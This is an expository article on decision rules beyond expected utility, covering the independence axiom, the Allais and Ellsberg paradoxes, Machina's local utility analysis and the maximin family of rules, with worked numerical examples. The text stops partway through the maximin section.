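# Decision rules beyond expected utility: maximin, mean-standard deviation, Value-at-Risk, Conditional Value-at-Risk and prospect theory

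## Beliefs, actions and expected utility

Decision theory is the study of how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, when the result depends on facts she does not know. It draws on economics, philosophy, statistics and psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes it as a theory of beliefs and desires as much as a theory of choice. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives each possible result a number for how good it is. For each action, she multiplies each result's number by its probability and adds up the products, then takes the action with the highest total.

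Several other rules start from the same beliefs and payoffs but combine them differently. Maximin ranks an action by its worst case, and entered modern decision theory mainly through the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. Mean minus standard deviation subtracts a penalty for spread from the average payoff, and goes back to Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on choosing investment portfolios. Value-at-Risk ranks an action by a single point in the bad tail of its payoffs. Banks used it to manage trading risk, and bank regulators adopted it in the 1990s. Conditional Value-at-Risk, which averages the payoffs in that tail, came from mathematicians who found Value-at-Risk defective. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose rather than prescribe how they should.

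These origins matter for judging the rules. Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink (2022), in *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents*, point out that the properties people want in a measure of financial risk make sense for managing a portfolio but may have little to do with how a person decides.

### States, beliefs and payoffs

A state is one way the world may be, described in enough detail to determine the outcome of each action. The philosopher Johanna Thoma notes that, since Leonard Savage's work of 1954, the standard way to write a decision problem has been as a matrix with a row for each action, a column for each state and an outcome in each cell. Here each outcome is a payoff, a number such as a sum of money, and x(ω, a) is the payoff of action a in state ω.

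A belief μ is a probability distribution over the states, where μ(ω) is the probability the agent gives to state ω. An action and a belief together yield a lottery, which is a list of payoffs with their probabilities. Two different actions can yield the same lottery, as a bet on heads and a bet on tails do if the coin is fair. Nearly all the rules above depend only on the lottery, a property mathematicians call law invariance.

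The value of action a at belief μ is ρ(μ, a), and the agent picks the action with the highest value. This notation assumes that she has a single probability distribution. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reviews the evidence against this assumption, starting with Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 article. An agent who holds a set of distributions and cannot choose among them faces ambiguity, and the form ρ(μ, a) must be extended to represent her choices.

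One small problem will serve to compare the rules. There are four states and four actions, with payoffs in some unit of money.

| Action | State 1 (0.05) | State 2 (0.15) | State 3 (0.75) | State 4 (0.05) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B | −100 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 52 |
| C | 20 | 45 | 50 | 50 | 47.75 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 40 | 420 | 51 |

A is a sure thing. B resembles selling insurance, with a steady income and an occasional disaster. C gives up a little of that income for protection, and D is mostly a long shot on state 4.

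One action dominates another if it pays at least as much in every state and more in some. Similarly, one lottery first-order stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every payoff level, and a higher probability for some. None of the four actions dominates any other in either sense, so a sensible agent could pick any of them, though choosing A would take a good deal of caution.

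### Expected utility and linearity in beliefs

The oldest rule is to maximise the mean, and a risk-neutral agent, who does just that, picks B. Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, traces this rule to Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat in the seventeenth century and its downfall to a puzzle of Nicholas Bernoulli's. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds 50 cents to the mean, so the mean is infinite, yet few people would give up more than a modest sum to play. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer each proposed that $2,000 need not be worth twice as much as $1,000. On their view the agent averages the utility u of the payoff:

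ρ(μ, a) = Σ μ(ω) u(x(ω, a)), summed over all states ω.

If u is the logarithm of total wealth and the player starts with $50,000, the coin game is worth about $9 to her.

Expected utility gives up one kind of linearity and keeps another, as Machina observes. The value no longer rises in proportion to the payoffs, but the probabilities still enter as plain multipliers. For any two beliefs μ and ν, and any weight λ between 0 and 1,

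ρ(λμ + (1 − λ)ν, a) = λρ(μ, a) + (1 − λ)ρ(ν, a).

An action's value is linear in beliefs, meaning that its value under a mixture of two beliefs is the same mixture of its values under each. This linearity is equivalent to the independence axiom, the condition that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

Linearity has consequences that hold whatever the utility function. Machina's example is a choice between one large nuclear plant and two smaller ones on separate sites. Building two plants roughly doubles the chance of an accident but reduces its size. An expected-utility maximiser would accept a larger loss if its probability fell by enough to compensate. If the probability of the loss doubles while its size stays the same, the reduction in probability that she requires for each extra unit of loss must double too.

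One qualification belongs to the definition. Only the ranking of actions affects choice, so any increasing transformation of ρ, applied to all actions alike, describes the same agent. A formula may therefore look nonlinear and still be expected utility in disguise. (The utility function u has less freedom. One may move its zero and change its unit, but bending it changes the agent's choices.)

### Two meanings of risk aversion

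In economics, "risk-averse" usually means that u is concave, so each further unit of payoff adds less utility than the one before. Such an agent always prefers getting the mean of a gamble for certain to taking the gamble. The table below uses u(x) = −exp(−x/50), and the certainty equivalent is the sure payoff that the agent ranks equal to the action.

| Action | Mean | Expected utility | Certainty equivalent |
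|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | −0.549 | 30.0 |
| B | 52 | −0.656 | 21.1 |
| C | 47.75 | −0.389 | 47.2 |
| D | 51 | −0.537 | 31.1 |

This agent picks C, and B drops from first place to last. The expected utility she assigns to each action is still linear in her beliefs. If p is the probability of state 1, the expected utility of B is −0.301 − 7.088p, so raising p by one percentage point lowers it by about 0.071, whether p starts at 0 or at 50%. Her caution comes entirely from her utilities, which are −7.39 for a payoff of −100 and −0.30 for a payoff of 60. This caution makes her prefer the sure 30 to B once p exceeds about 3.5%, whereas a risk-neutral agent prefers B until p reaches 18.75%.

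The certainty equivalents are an example of expected utility in disguise. Their formula, −50 ln E[exp(−x/50)], is nonlinear in μ because of the logarithm. *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) lists the same formula, with the sign reversed and 1/50 replaced by a general β, as the entropic risk measure. The certainty equivalent also has a second form that looks even less like expected utility. For every alternative belief Q, the agent adds the mean payoff under Q to a penalty that grows with the distance of Q from μ, and she then takes the lowest total. Although this sounds like a pessimist who distrusts her own probabilities, it ranks actions exactly as exponential utility does, because the logarithm changes the values of the actions but not their order.

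Other rules stay nonlinear under any relabelling. Anunrojwong and colleagues call an agent risk-conscious if her utility ρ(μ, a) may be nonlinear in her belief μ. They stress that this is different from economists' notion of risk aversion and much more general. Expected utility is the special case in which ρ(μ, a) is linear in μ for every action a.

Their example is a customer who must decide whether to join a queue she cannot see. She takes her average wait, adds the standard deviation times some fixed multiple, and joins only if the total is under a certain threshold. Suppose the multiple is 1, the threshold is 32 minutes, and the wait will be either 10 or 30 minutes. She joins if she is certain of either wait. If she gives the long wait a probability of 0.8, the mean is 26 minutes and the standard deviation is 8, which add up to 34, so she does not join. If her criterion were linear in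 her beliefs, or an increasing transformation of a linear one, its value for the mixed belief would lie between its values for the two certain ones. Since 34 is not between 10 and 30, she is not maximising expected utility with any utility function. Her choice region for joining, the set of beliefs at which she joins, has a gap in the middle.

Expected utility makes the importance of an outcome directly proportional to its probability, as Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*. The philosopher Lara Buchak, whose rival rule the paper discusses, holds that reasoning from ends to means requires only that an improvement in any possible outcome count in favour of the gamble, not that it count in proportion to the outcome's probability.

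An agent who maximises expected utility at every step can also have a nonlinear ρ. If she will act again after learning more, a change in her present belief alters both her later choices and the probabilities she assigns to their results, so the value she places on a present action may be nonlinear in her belief. A nonlinear ρ therefore does not by itself prove an unusual attitude to risk.

### Gains, losses and tails

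Much of the literature on risk comes from finance and statistics, where authors measure outcomes as losses, so smaller numbers are better. The formulas from here on use payoffs, so larger numbers are better, and a loss is a payoff with its sign reversed. With this change of sign, the rule that Wald's followers call minimax becomes maximin, a risk measure to be minimised becomes a value to be maximised, and a convex measure becomes a concave value.

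The tail rules need a second conversion. Anunrojwong and colleagues define Value-at-Risk as the smallest number t such that the probability of a loss above t is at most 1 − α, and negate it to get a utility. In payoffs, this utility is the largest number q such that the probability of getting less than q is at most 1 − α. Their α is a confidence level, typically near 1. The tail level, which is the share of worst outcomes that the rule takes into account, is 1 − α, so a 90% confidence level corresponds to a 10% tail.

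Below, α is the tail level. If a bank reports a Value-at-Risk of 5 million at 90% confidence, α is 0.1 and the payoff is −5 million. Conditional Value-at-Risk, the average loss beyond a threshold, becomes the average payoff over the worst outcomes, which have total probability α.

### Two kinds of mixing

"Mixing" two prospects can mean two things, and arguments about risk often depend on which is meant. In an outcome mixture, the agent diversifies by holding part of each prospect, so her payoff in each state is a weighted average of theirs. In a probability mixture, a random device gives her one prospect or the other, so the distribution of her payoff is a weighted average of their distributions.

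An outcome mixture of B and D in equal parts pays −50, 30, 50 and 240 in the four states. The probability mixture, a coin toss between B and D, pays −100 with probability 0.025, 0 with probability 0.1, 40 with probability 0.375, 60 with probability 0.475 and 420 with probability 0.025. Both have a mean of 51.5, but the outcome mixture halves B's possible loss of 100 without changing its probability of 0.05, while the coin toss halves the probability instead.

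The agent with exponential utility values the coin toss at −0.596, halfway between her values for B and D. No expected-utility maximiser can strictly prefer a toss between two prospects to both of them. She values the diversified holding at −0.495, which is better than either B or D alone. *Risk Measures on P(R) and Value At Risk with Probability/Loss function* (2012) makes the same distinction mathematically. Mixing the distributions of two positions gives the distribution of a third position, which in general is not the portfolio made from the two.

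Linearity in beliefs concerns probability mixtures. When an agent's belief is a mixture of μ and ν, the lottery from each action is the same mixture of that action's lotteries under μ and ν, and payments are not averaged within a state. *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (Yaari, 1987) replaces independence for probability mixtures with independence for outcome mixtures, which combine the payments directly. The resulting theory is linear in payoffs and nonlinear in probabilities, the reverse of expected utility.

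An agent's attitude to diversifying between two prospects does not generally determine her attitude to randomising between them. In *Concave/convex weighting and utility functions for risk*, however, Wakker and Yang (2021) proved that in Yaari's theory an agent never finds diversifying worse than both prospects if and only if she never finds randomising better than both.

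## The case for being linear in probabilities

Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, stress that the rule of taking a weighted average of utilities is a theorem, which follows from a few simpler assumptions about preference. An agent who uses a different rule must therefore reject at least one of those assumptions, usually independence.

### From the axioms to the formula

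The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known set of assumptions in the 1940s, for an agent who compares lotteries with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one or ranks them equal.
- Transitivity: if she ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, she ranks L at least as high as N.
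- Continuity: if she ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to her as M.
- Independence: as before, mixing L and M with the same N, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

The axioms imply that she ranks lotteries by expected utility. By continuity, each payoff x is as good to her as some lottery between the best and worst payoffs on offer, and u(x) is the probability of the best payoff in that lottery. By independence, she can replace each payoff in a lottery that pays xᵢ with probability pᵢ by its equivalent lottery without changing the rank of the whole. Only the best and worst payoffs then remain, and the probability of the best is Σ pᵢu(xᵢ). Independence also implies that she prefers a higher chance of the best payoff to a lower one, so she ranks lotteries by this sum, which is their expected utility.

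### The probability triangle

With only three payoffs, x₁ < x₂ < x₃, a diagram can show what independence does. Two probabilities, p₁ and p₃, are enough to describe a lottery over them, since p₂ = 1 − p₁ − p₃. Plotting p₁ on the horizontal axis and p₃ on the vertical axis puts every lottery in a triangle, a diagram that HET Website's *The Early Debates* credits to the economist Jacob Marschak in 1950. Moving up shifts probability from x₂ to x₃, and moving left shifts it from x₁ to x₂, so an agent who respects dominance likes both moves. An indifference curve joins lotteries that she ranks equally.

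Independence makes these curves straight. If she ranks P and Q equal, independence requires her to rank them equal after each is mixed with Q in the same proportion. Mixing Q with itself gives Q, so she must rank every mixture of P and Q equal to Q. These mixtures form the straight line between P and Q.

The curves must also be parallel. Mixing a third lottery R, which lies off the line through P and Q, with each of them in the same proportion gives λP + (1 − λ)R and λQ + (1 − λ)R. She ranks these mixtures equal, and they differ by λ(P − Q), so the line joining them is parallel to the line from P to Q.

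All the lines have the slope

(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) / (u(x₃) − u(x₂)).

A steeper indifference curve means more aversion to risk. For payoffs of −100, 30 and 60, the slope is 4.3 for a risk-neutral agent and 27.6 for the agent with exponential utility. For every percentage point of probability that moves from 30 down to −100, she requires 27.6 points to move from 30 up to 60, whichever lottery she starts from. As Machina points out, the slope of one indifference curve determines all her preferences in the triangle.

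### Only one branch will happen

The classic defence of independence uses a coin toss, which need not be fair. If the coin lands tails, the agent gets lottery N whatever she chooses. If it lands heads, she gets L or M, and she must choose between them before the toss. Her choice makes a difference only if the coin lands heads, and then it is a plain choice between L and M. So it seems that she should choose as she would without the coin, whatever N is.

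Ordinary goods do not work like this. Milk can make tea more valuable because the drinker has both at once, so nobody expects the value of a shopping basket to be a sum over its items. The branches of a lottery exclude one another, and the agent never has L and N together. Anyone who lets N change her ranking of L and M must explain how something that does not happen can make a difference to something that does. (Defenders also argue that people who break independence will be inconsistent over time, which is a separate argument.)

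Savage extended the same idea to choices where the probabilities are not given. In the example that opens Savage's *The sure-thing principle* (reissued in 2012), a businessman is considering buying a property and believes that the next presidential election will affect its value. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting to find out. The formal principle is slightly more general: if two actions have the same payoffs in some states, a person's ranking of them depends only on the other states, whatever the shared payoffs are.

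Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities as given, whereas Savage's derives them from how an agent ranks actions. If her rankings satisfy the sure-thing principle and his other postulates, she maximises expected utility with respect to some utility function and a unique probability distribution. For example, if she would rather win $100 if it rains than if it snows, she thinks rain is more probable. The practical lesson, roughly as Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) put it in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, is that even an agent who does not know the probabilities had better adopt some, because she cannot satisfy the axioms otherwise.

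The sure-thing principle thus supports both the claim that an agent has a single belief and the claim that value is linear in that belief. Two famous problems challenge these claims.

### Allais and the missing utility function

The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices, which one can present as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
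|---|---|---|---|
| F | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| G | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| F′ | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| G′ | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Asked to choose between F and G, most people take the sure million. Between F′ and G′, most take G′, where the chance of winning is 10% instead of 11% but the prize is five times larger. Writing utilities with payoffs in millions, the preference for F means

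u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

The preference for G′ means

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The two conclusions contradict each other, so no utility function fits. In the table, F and G give the same prize on tickets 12–100, and so do F′ and G′. Without that last column, the choice between F and G is identical to the choice between F′ and G′.

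In the triangle, the lines from F to G and from F′ to G′ both have a slope of 10. An expected-utility maximiser whose indifference lines are steeper than that chooses F and F′, and one with flatter lines chooses G and G′. People who choose F and G′, the common pattern, must have indifference curves steeper than 10 near F and flatter than 10 near F′, so their curves must fan out.

The pattern Allais found also appears with other numbers. Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, reports that Kahneman and Tversky found that 86% of subjects preferred a 90% chance of $3,000 to a 45% chance of $6,000, while 73% preferred a 0.1% chance of $6,000 to a 0.2% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with every chance of winning divided by 450, and by independence this should not change which gamble a person prefers.

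### Ellsberg and the missing probability

In Ellsberg's best-known problem, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. If they assigned a single probability to each color, the first preference would imply p(red) > p(black). The second would imply p(black) + p(yellow) > p(red) + p(yellow), and hence p(black) > p(red). No probability distribution fits both preferences. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, since the two bets in each pair pay the same if yellow is drawn.

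Dean and Ortoleva (2012) observe in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging* that both paradoxes are failures of some form of linearity, and that one might expect a pessimist to show both. But the two need different fixes. The derivation above barely uses expected utility, and applies to any agent who has one belief and prefers a higher chance of $100 to a lower one. So an agent with one belief who uses her probabilities nonlinearly can make the Allais choices but still not the Ellsberg choices. Maximin can't explain the Ellsberg choices either if it looks only at the worst payoff, because all four bets can pay nothing and it therefore ranks them equally.

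### Mistakes, thin descriptions and a disputed axiom

Savage's answer to Allais was that the choices are mistakes. He had picked F and G′ himself when he first met the problem, but decided on reflection that he had been wrong. If everyone reacted like that, the paradox would only show an error that people correct when they think again. Machina notes that three experiments gave subjects written arguments on both sides and found no predominant swing towards expected utility. In one of them, by Moskowitz in 1974, 93% of the initial Allais-type choices survived written arguments alone, and 73% survived when the subjects also discussed them.

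These figures weaken Savage's defence of the axiom, which was that reasonable people would want to follow his postulates once they had thought about them. They do not refute the axiom itself, because people can persist in an error. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, challenged Savage's defence by describing reasonable people who neither wish nor tend to conform to the postulates. Savage was among those who kept to choices that violated the postulates when Ellsberg presented him with the urn problems.

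Another way to save expected utility is to describe the outcomes more fully. Someone who draws ticket 1 under G gets nothing and knows that she turned down a guaranteed million. Under G′ she also gets nothing, but she would probably have got nothing whichever option she chose. Suppose regret under G lowers her utility by r, and set u(0) = 0, u(1) = 1 and u(5) = 1.15. Then F has expected utility 1 and G has 1.005 − 0.01r, while F′ has 0.11 and G′ has 0.115. If r is above 0.5, she maximises expected utility by choosing F and G′.

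Many people may well feel this way, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two worries about the method. First, if any difference in what might have been can count as a difference in outcome, the theory fits every pattern of choice. Second, the theorems require preferences over all combinations of outcomes, including impossible ones, such as a guarantee of "nothing, after turning down a sure million" when nobody offered a million.

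Regret theory builds the comparison into the decision rule. Its agent chooses between two actions by the average of a function r(x, y), her satisfaction at getting x when the other action would have paid y. Machina shows that this reduces to expected utility when r(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). Other functions can produce the Allais pattern, but they can also make her preferences cyclic, which violates transitivity. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) proposed refocusing the dispute between Allais and Savage on transitivity and on the principle that only the distribution of payoffs matters.

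Allais thought the axiom was wrong. Szpiro, in *A Million for Sure*, quotes his explanation that people accept it because "they do not realize all the implications". On this view, the coin argument assumes what it is meant to prove. Before the draw, the agent is choosing a whole lottery, which can have features that none of its branches has. F guarantees at least a million. Replacing the last 89 tickets with blanks removes that guarantee, so the change matters even though it is the same for F and G. A defender of the axiom can reply that the agent only ever receives a payoff, not a guarantee. The two sides disagree about whether features of the whole lottery are worth caring about for their own sake, and arguments about what the agent would choose if the coin landed heads cannot settle that.

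Putting all caution into the utility function also has drawbacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two. One cannot stand a second cup. The other would enjoy it just as much as the first, but hates to risk having none. Expected utility gives both the same concave utility function. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that, under expected utility, caution about small bets can imply extreme caution about large ones. If an agent at every level of wealth turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, her marginal utility must fall to at most 10/11 of its previous value with each additional $210 of wealth. This decline compounds, so she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

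Defenders of a single belief have a good reply to Ellsberg in the simplest case, an urn with 100 balls of two colours in unknown proportion. The information about the two colours is symmetric, so each should have a probability of 50%. The agent can even guarantee a 50% chance of winning, whatever is in the urn, by tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. Gilboa and Marinacci answer that the urns are misleadingly neat. They entered an imaginary 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators of heart-disease risk and got estimates from 25% to 53%. Neither symmetry nor the axioms pick out one of these numbers. They argue that choosing one arbitrarily may be less rational than admitting that you don't know.

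In Ellsberg's alternative, the agent has a best estimate of the probabilities but does not fully trust it. She gives weight ρ to expected utility under that estimate and 1 − ρ to the lowest expected utility under any distribution she considers possible. If she estimates a probability of one third for each colour, and winning has utility 1, the four bets are worth 1/3, ρ/3, (1 + ρ)/3 and 2/3. She therefore makes the common choices whenever ρ is below 1.

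### Expected utility in the small

Defenders had a practical complaint too: without independence, a theory of choice predicts almost nothing. Machina (1982), in *"Expected Utility" Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, met it by assuming only that the value V of a lottery is smooth in the probabilities. Anyone can then treat V as calculus treats a curve, and replace it near any point by its tangent. For a small change dᵢ in each probability,

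V(p + d) − V(p) ≈ Σ U(xᵢ; p) dᵢ, where U(xᵢ; p) = ∂V/∂pᵢ,

and the error shrinks faster than the change. The right-hand side is a change in expected utility. Close to p, then, the agent ranks changes as if she had the utility function U(·; p), her local utility function at p. At a distant lottery she has a different one. In the triangle, her curves may bend, but each has a tangent line, and near the point of contact she behaves like an agent whose indifference curves are all parallel to it.

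Properties shared by all of an agent's local utility functions also govern her choices between very different lotteries, because a large change in a lottery can be built from small ones. Machina proved that she respects first-order stochastic dominance if and only if all these functions are increasing, and that she dislikes every increase in spread around an unchanged mean if and only if they are all concave. For example, an agent who maximizes mean minus k times the variance has local utility x − kx² + 2kmx, where m is the mean of the current lottery. This function is concave everywhere, but it decreases above m + 1/(2k), so she can prefer a dominated lottery to the one that dominates it.

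The indifference curves fan out under one further assumption, that the local utility function becomes more concave as lotteries improve in the sense of dominance. The curves are then steeper towards the top left of the triangle, which produces both Allais's pattern and Kahneman and Tversky's. The result preserves many of the tools of expected utility, though not the claim that a rational agent has one utility function for all lotteries.

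Most of the rules compared here are not smooth, as action B shows. It pays −100 in state 1, which has probability p, and 60 otherwise. Maximin values it at 60 when p is zero and at −100 for any p above zero. With a 10% tail, Value-at-Risk makes the same jump at p = 0.1. Both rules violate continuity as well as independence, since under either rule no mixture of 60 and −100 is exactly as good as a sure 30. Conditional Value-at-Risk falls in a straight line from 60 to −100 as p rises from 0 to 0.1 and then stays flat, so it has a kink but no jump. Mean minus standard deviation is smooth except at certainty, where introducing risk initially raises the standard deviation at an infinite rate.

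Rank-dependent rules are smooth in the probabilities when payoffs are fixed and the weighting function is smooth, and Maccheroni and Marinacci (2014) computed local utilities for prospect theory. But the rules have kinks when payoffs can vary, because outcomes change rank when one payoff overtakes another. Machina points out that the original 1979 version of prospect theory must sometimes rank a dominated lottery above the one that dominates it, which he considers unacceptable even in a descriptive theory.

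In *On the Economic Meaning of Machina's Fréchet Differentiability Assumption*, Safra and Segal (2002) found a general reason for these failures. Suppose an agent's ranking of lotteries stays the same when every payoff rises by the same amount, and also when every payoff doubles. They proved that her preferences are smooth, in Machina's sense, only if she maximises the mean. Maximin, mean minus standard deviation and both tail rules all meet these two conditions. An agent with smooth preferences also stops short of full insurance when she can choose her level of cover and each extra unit costs more than the claims it is expected to pay, so Machina's theory excludes anyone who insures fully at such a price.

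## Maximin: judging an action by its worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the action whose worst case is best. Writers use the name for three rules: one takes the worst case over states, another over utility functions and the third over beliefs.

### Three rules with one name

Abraham Wald's rule takes the worst case over states:

W(a) = min x(ω, a), over all states ω.

Wald's rule does not use probabilities, except perhaps to determine which states are possible. In the four-action problem, the worst payoffs are 30 for A, −100 for B, 20 for C and 0 for D, so the rule picks A. It would still pick A if state 1 had a probability of one in a billion, or if C's payoff were a million in the other three states. Replacing payoffs with utilities doesn't change the choice either, because any increasing utility function is lowest at the lowest payoff. An agent who follows the rule therefore needs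 only to rank payoffs, not to measure how much better one is than another.

Another rule keeps a single belief μ and takes the worst case over a parameter θ of the utility function:

ρ(μ, a) = min over θ of Σ μ(ω) u(ω, a; θ).

Anunrojwong and colleagues include this rule among their risk-conscious utilities. It suits an agent who knows the odds but is unsure which preferences she should satisfy. Suppose she is buying a concert ticket for a friend, and doesn't know whether the orchestra will play Mozart or Bartók, or which of them the friend likes. The ticket has utility 10 if the programme suits the friend and 0 if it doesn't. If Mozart has probability p, the expected utility is 10p for a lover of Mozart and 10(1 − p) for a lover of Bartók, and the rule takes the lower figure. That figure is 0 when she is sure of the programme and rises to 5 when p is 0.5. If she could instead buy a book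 with a certain utility of 4, she would choose the ticket only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. For each possible taste, expected utility is linear in her belief, but the minimum of several linear functions is concave, so a mixture of two beliefs can have a higher value than either belief alone.

The third rule, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put on an axiomatic footing, replaces the single belief with a set C of probability distributions:

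V(a) = min over P in C of Σ P(ω) u(x(ω, a)).

If C has one member, the rule is the same as expected utility. If C contains every distribution over the states, the rule ranks actions the same way Wald's rule does, since the worst distribution for an action puts all its weight on the worst state. Anunrojwong and colleagues place this rule outside the risk-conscious class, in which the agent has one distribution.

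Wald's problem was closer to the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule than his formula suggests. A statistician must choose a procedure, such as a test for accepting a batch of goods, without knowing the true proportion of defects. Each proportion determines the probability of every possible sample, so he can calculate a procedure's expected payoff for each proportion, but he has no probabilities for the proportions themselves. Stoye (2011) describes the classic problem the same way, with expected utility within each model of the world and no probabilities across models. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) quote Wald's view that the worst-case solution is generally reasonable when a prior distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it.

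### Choosing in complete ignorance

The mathematician John Milnor asked what an agent should do if she knows the possible states and payoffs but has no probabilities at all. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, approached the question through axioms. Wald's rule has three main rivals:

- Laplace's rule treats all states as equally probable and maximises expected utility.
- Hurwicz's rule, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, maximises h times the best payoff plus (1 − h) times the worst. The weight h, between 0 and 1, measures optimism.
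- Minimax regret, due to Savage, starts from the gap between an action's payoff in a state and the best payoff any available action gives there. It picks the action whose largest gap is smallest.

The table applies them to the four actions, taking payoffs as utilities.

| Action | Worst payoff (Wald) | Plain average (Laplace) | Hurwicz, h = 0.2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 30 | 390 |
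| B | −100 | 20 | −68 | 360 |
| C | 20 | 41.25 | 26 | 370 |
| D | 0 | 115 | 84 | 60 |

Wald's rule picks A and the other three pick D, on the strength of its 420 in state 4.

All four rules satisfy some basic conditions. The ranking is complete and transitive, the labels of states and actions don't matter (symmetry), and an action that pays more in every state ranks higher. A ranking that holds all along a converging sequence of payoffs also holds at the limit. This last condition is continuity in payoffs, which Wald's rule satisfies even though it violates continuity in probabilities. The rules part over four further axioms, which Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates:

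- Row adjunction: a new action does not change the ranking of the old ones.
- Column linearity: adding the same amount to every action's payoff in one state does not change the ranking.
- Column duplication: adding an exact copy of a state does not change the ranking.
- Convexity: if two actions rank equal, an outcome mixture of them in equal parts ranks at least as high as either.

| Axiom | Wald | Laplace | Hurwicz (h above 0) | Minimax regret |
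|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row adjunction | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Column linearity | no | yes | no | yes |
| Column duplication | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Convexity | yes | yes | no | yes |

Given the basic conditions, only Laplace's rule satisfies row adjunction and column linearity, and only Wald's satisfies row adjunction, column duplication and convexity. If convexity is replaced by the requirement that the zero and unit of utility make no difference, only Hurwicz's rule remains, with some value of h. Minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies the last three axioms in the table and a weaker form of row adjunction, which applies only when there is no state in which the new action beats all the old ones.

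Each rule has a visible flaw that comes from the axiom it fails to satisfy. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives an example for Laplace's rule. One option pays 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, and another pays 1 and 7, so the agent chooses the first option because its average is 5 and the other's is 4. If she describes the second state as two states with the same payoffs, the averages become 4 and 5 and her choice reverses.

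Under minimax regret, adding an action can change how the existing actions rank against each other. Without D, the largest regrets are 15 for C, 30 for A and 130 for B. Adding D moves B from last to first among these three, even though it changes nothing else about them.

Now suppose that an agent who follows Wald's rule will receive a gift of 200 in state 1 whatever she does. Her worst payoffs become 30 for A, 60 for B, 45 for C and 0 for D, and she switches from A to B. This seems easier to defend than the other two cases, since the gift insures her against the disaster that made B unattractive. But a defender of expected utility will say that the gift adds the same utility to every action, so it should not affect her choice. Stoye identifies von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom as the one that selects minimax regret over maximin.

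The proof that ignorance leads to judging actions by their worst case starts with each action written as a list of its payoffs, one per state.

1. By symmetry, (0, 1) and (1, 0) rank equal.
2. Duplicating the second state shows that (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) rank equal.
3. By symmetry again, (1, 0, 0) ranks equal to (0, 0, 1). Hence (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) rank equal, and so does anything between them, such as (0, 0.7, 1). Only the best and worst payoffs matter.
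4. (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) rank equal, so by convexity their mixture (0, ½, ½) ranks at least as high. It cannot rank higher, because it never pays more than (0, 1, 1). Halving the best payoff therefore makes no difference.
5. Halving it again and again, and using continuity, shows that (0, 0, 1) ranks equal to (0, 0, 0). Only the worst payoff matters.

The argument relies throughout on row adjunction, which lets comparisons between pairs carry over to larger menus. Hurwicz proved a version of the result in step 3, and *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* remarks that he derived a strong restriction from seemingly weak axioms.

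Step 3 conflicts with dominance because it ranks (0, 1, 1) equal to (0, 0, 1), although the first is better in one state and worse in none. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, give a market example of the same defect. A firm with a unit cost of 1 competes for one customer, who will pay up to 4, and it doesn't know its rival's price. A price of 1 earns nothing whatever the rival does, while a price of 3 earns nothing if the rival is cheaper and up to 2 if not. Wald's rule ranks the two prices equal, since the worst profit is zero for both.

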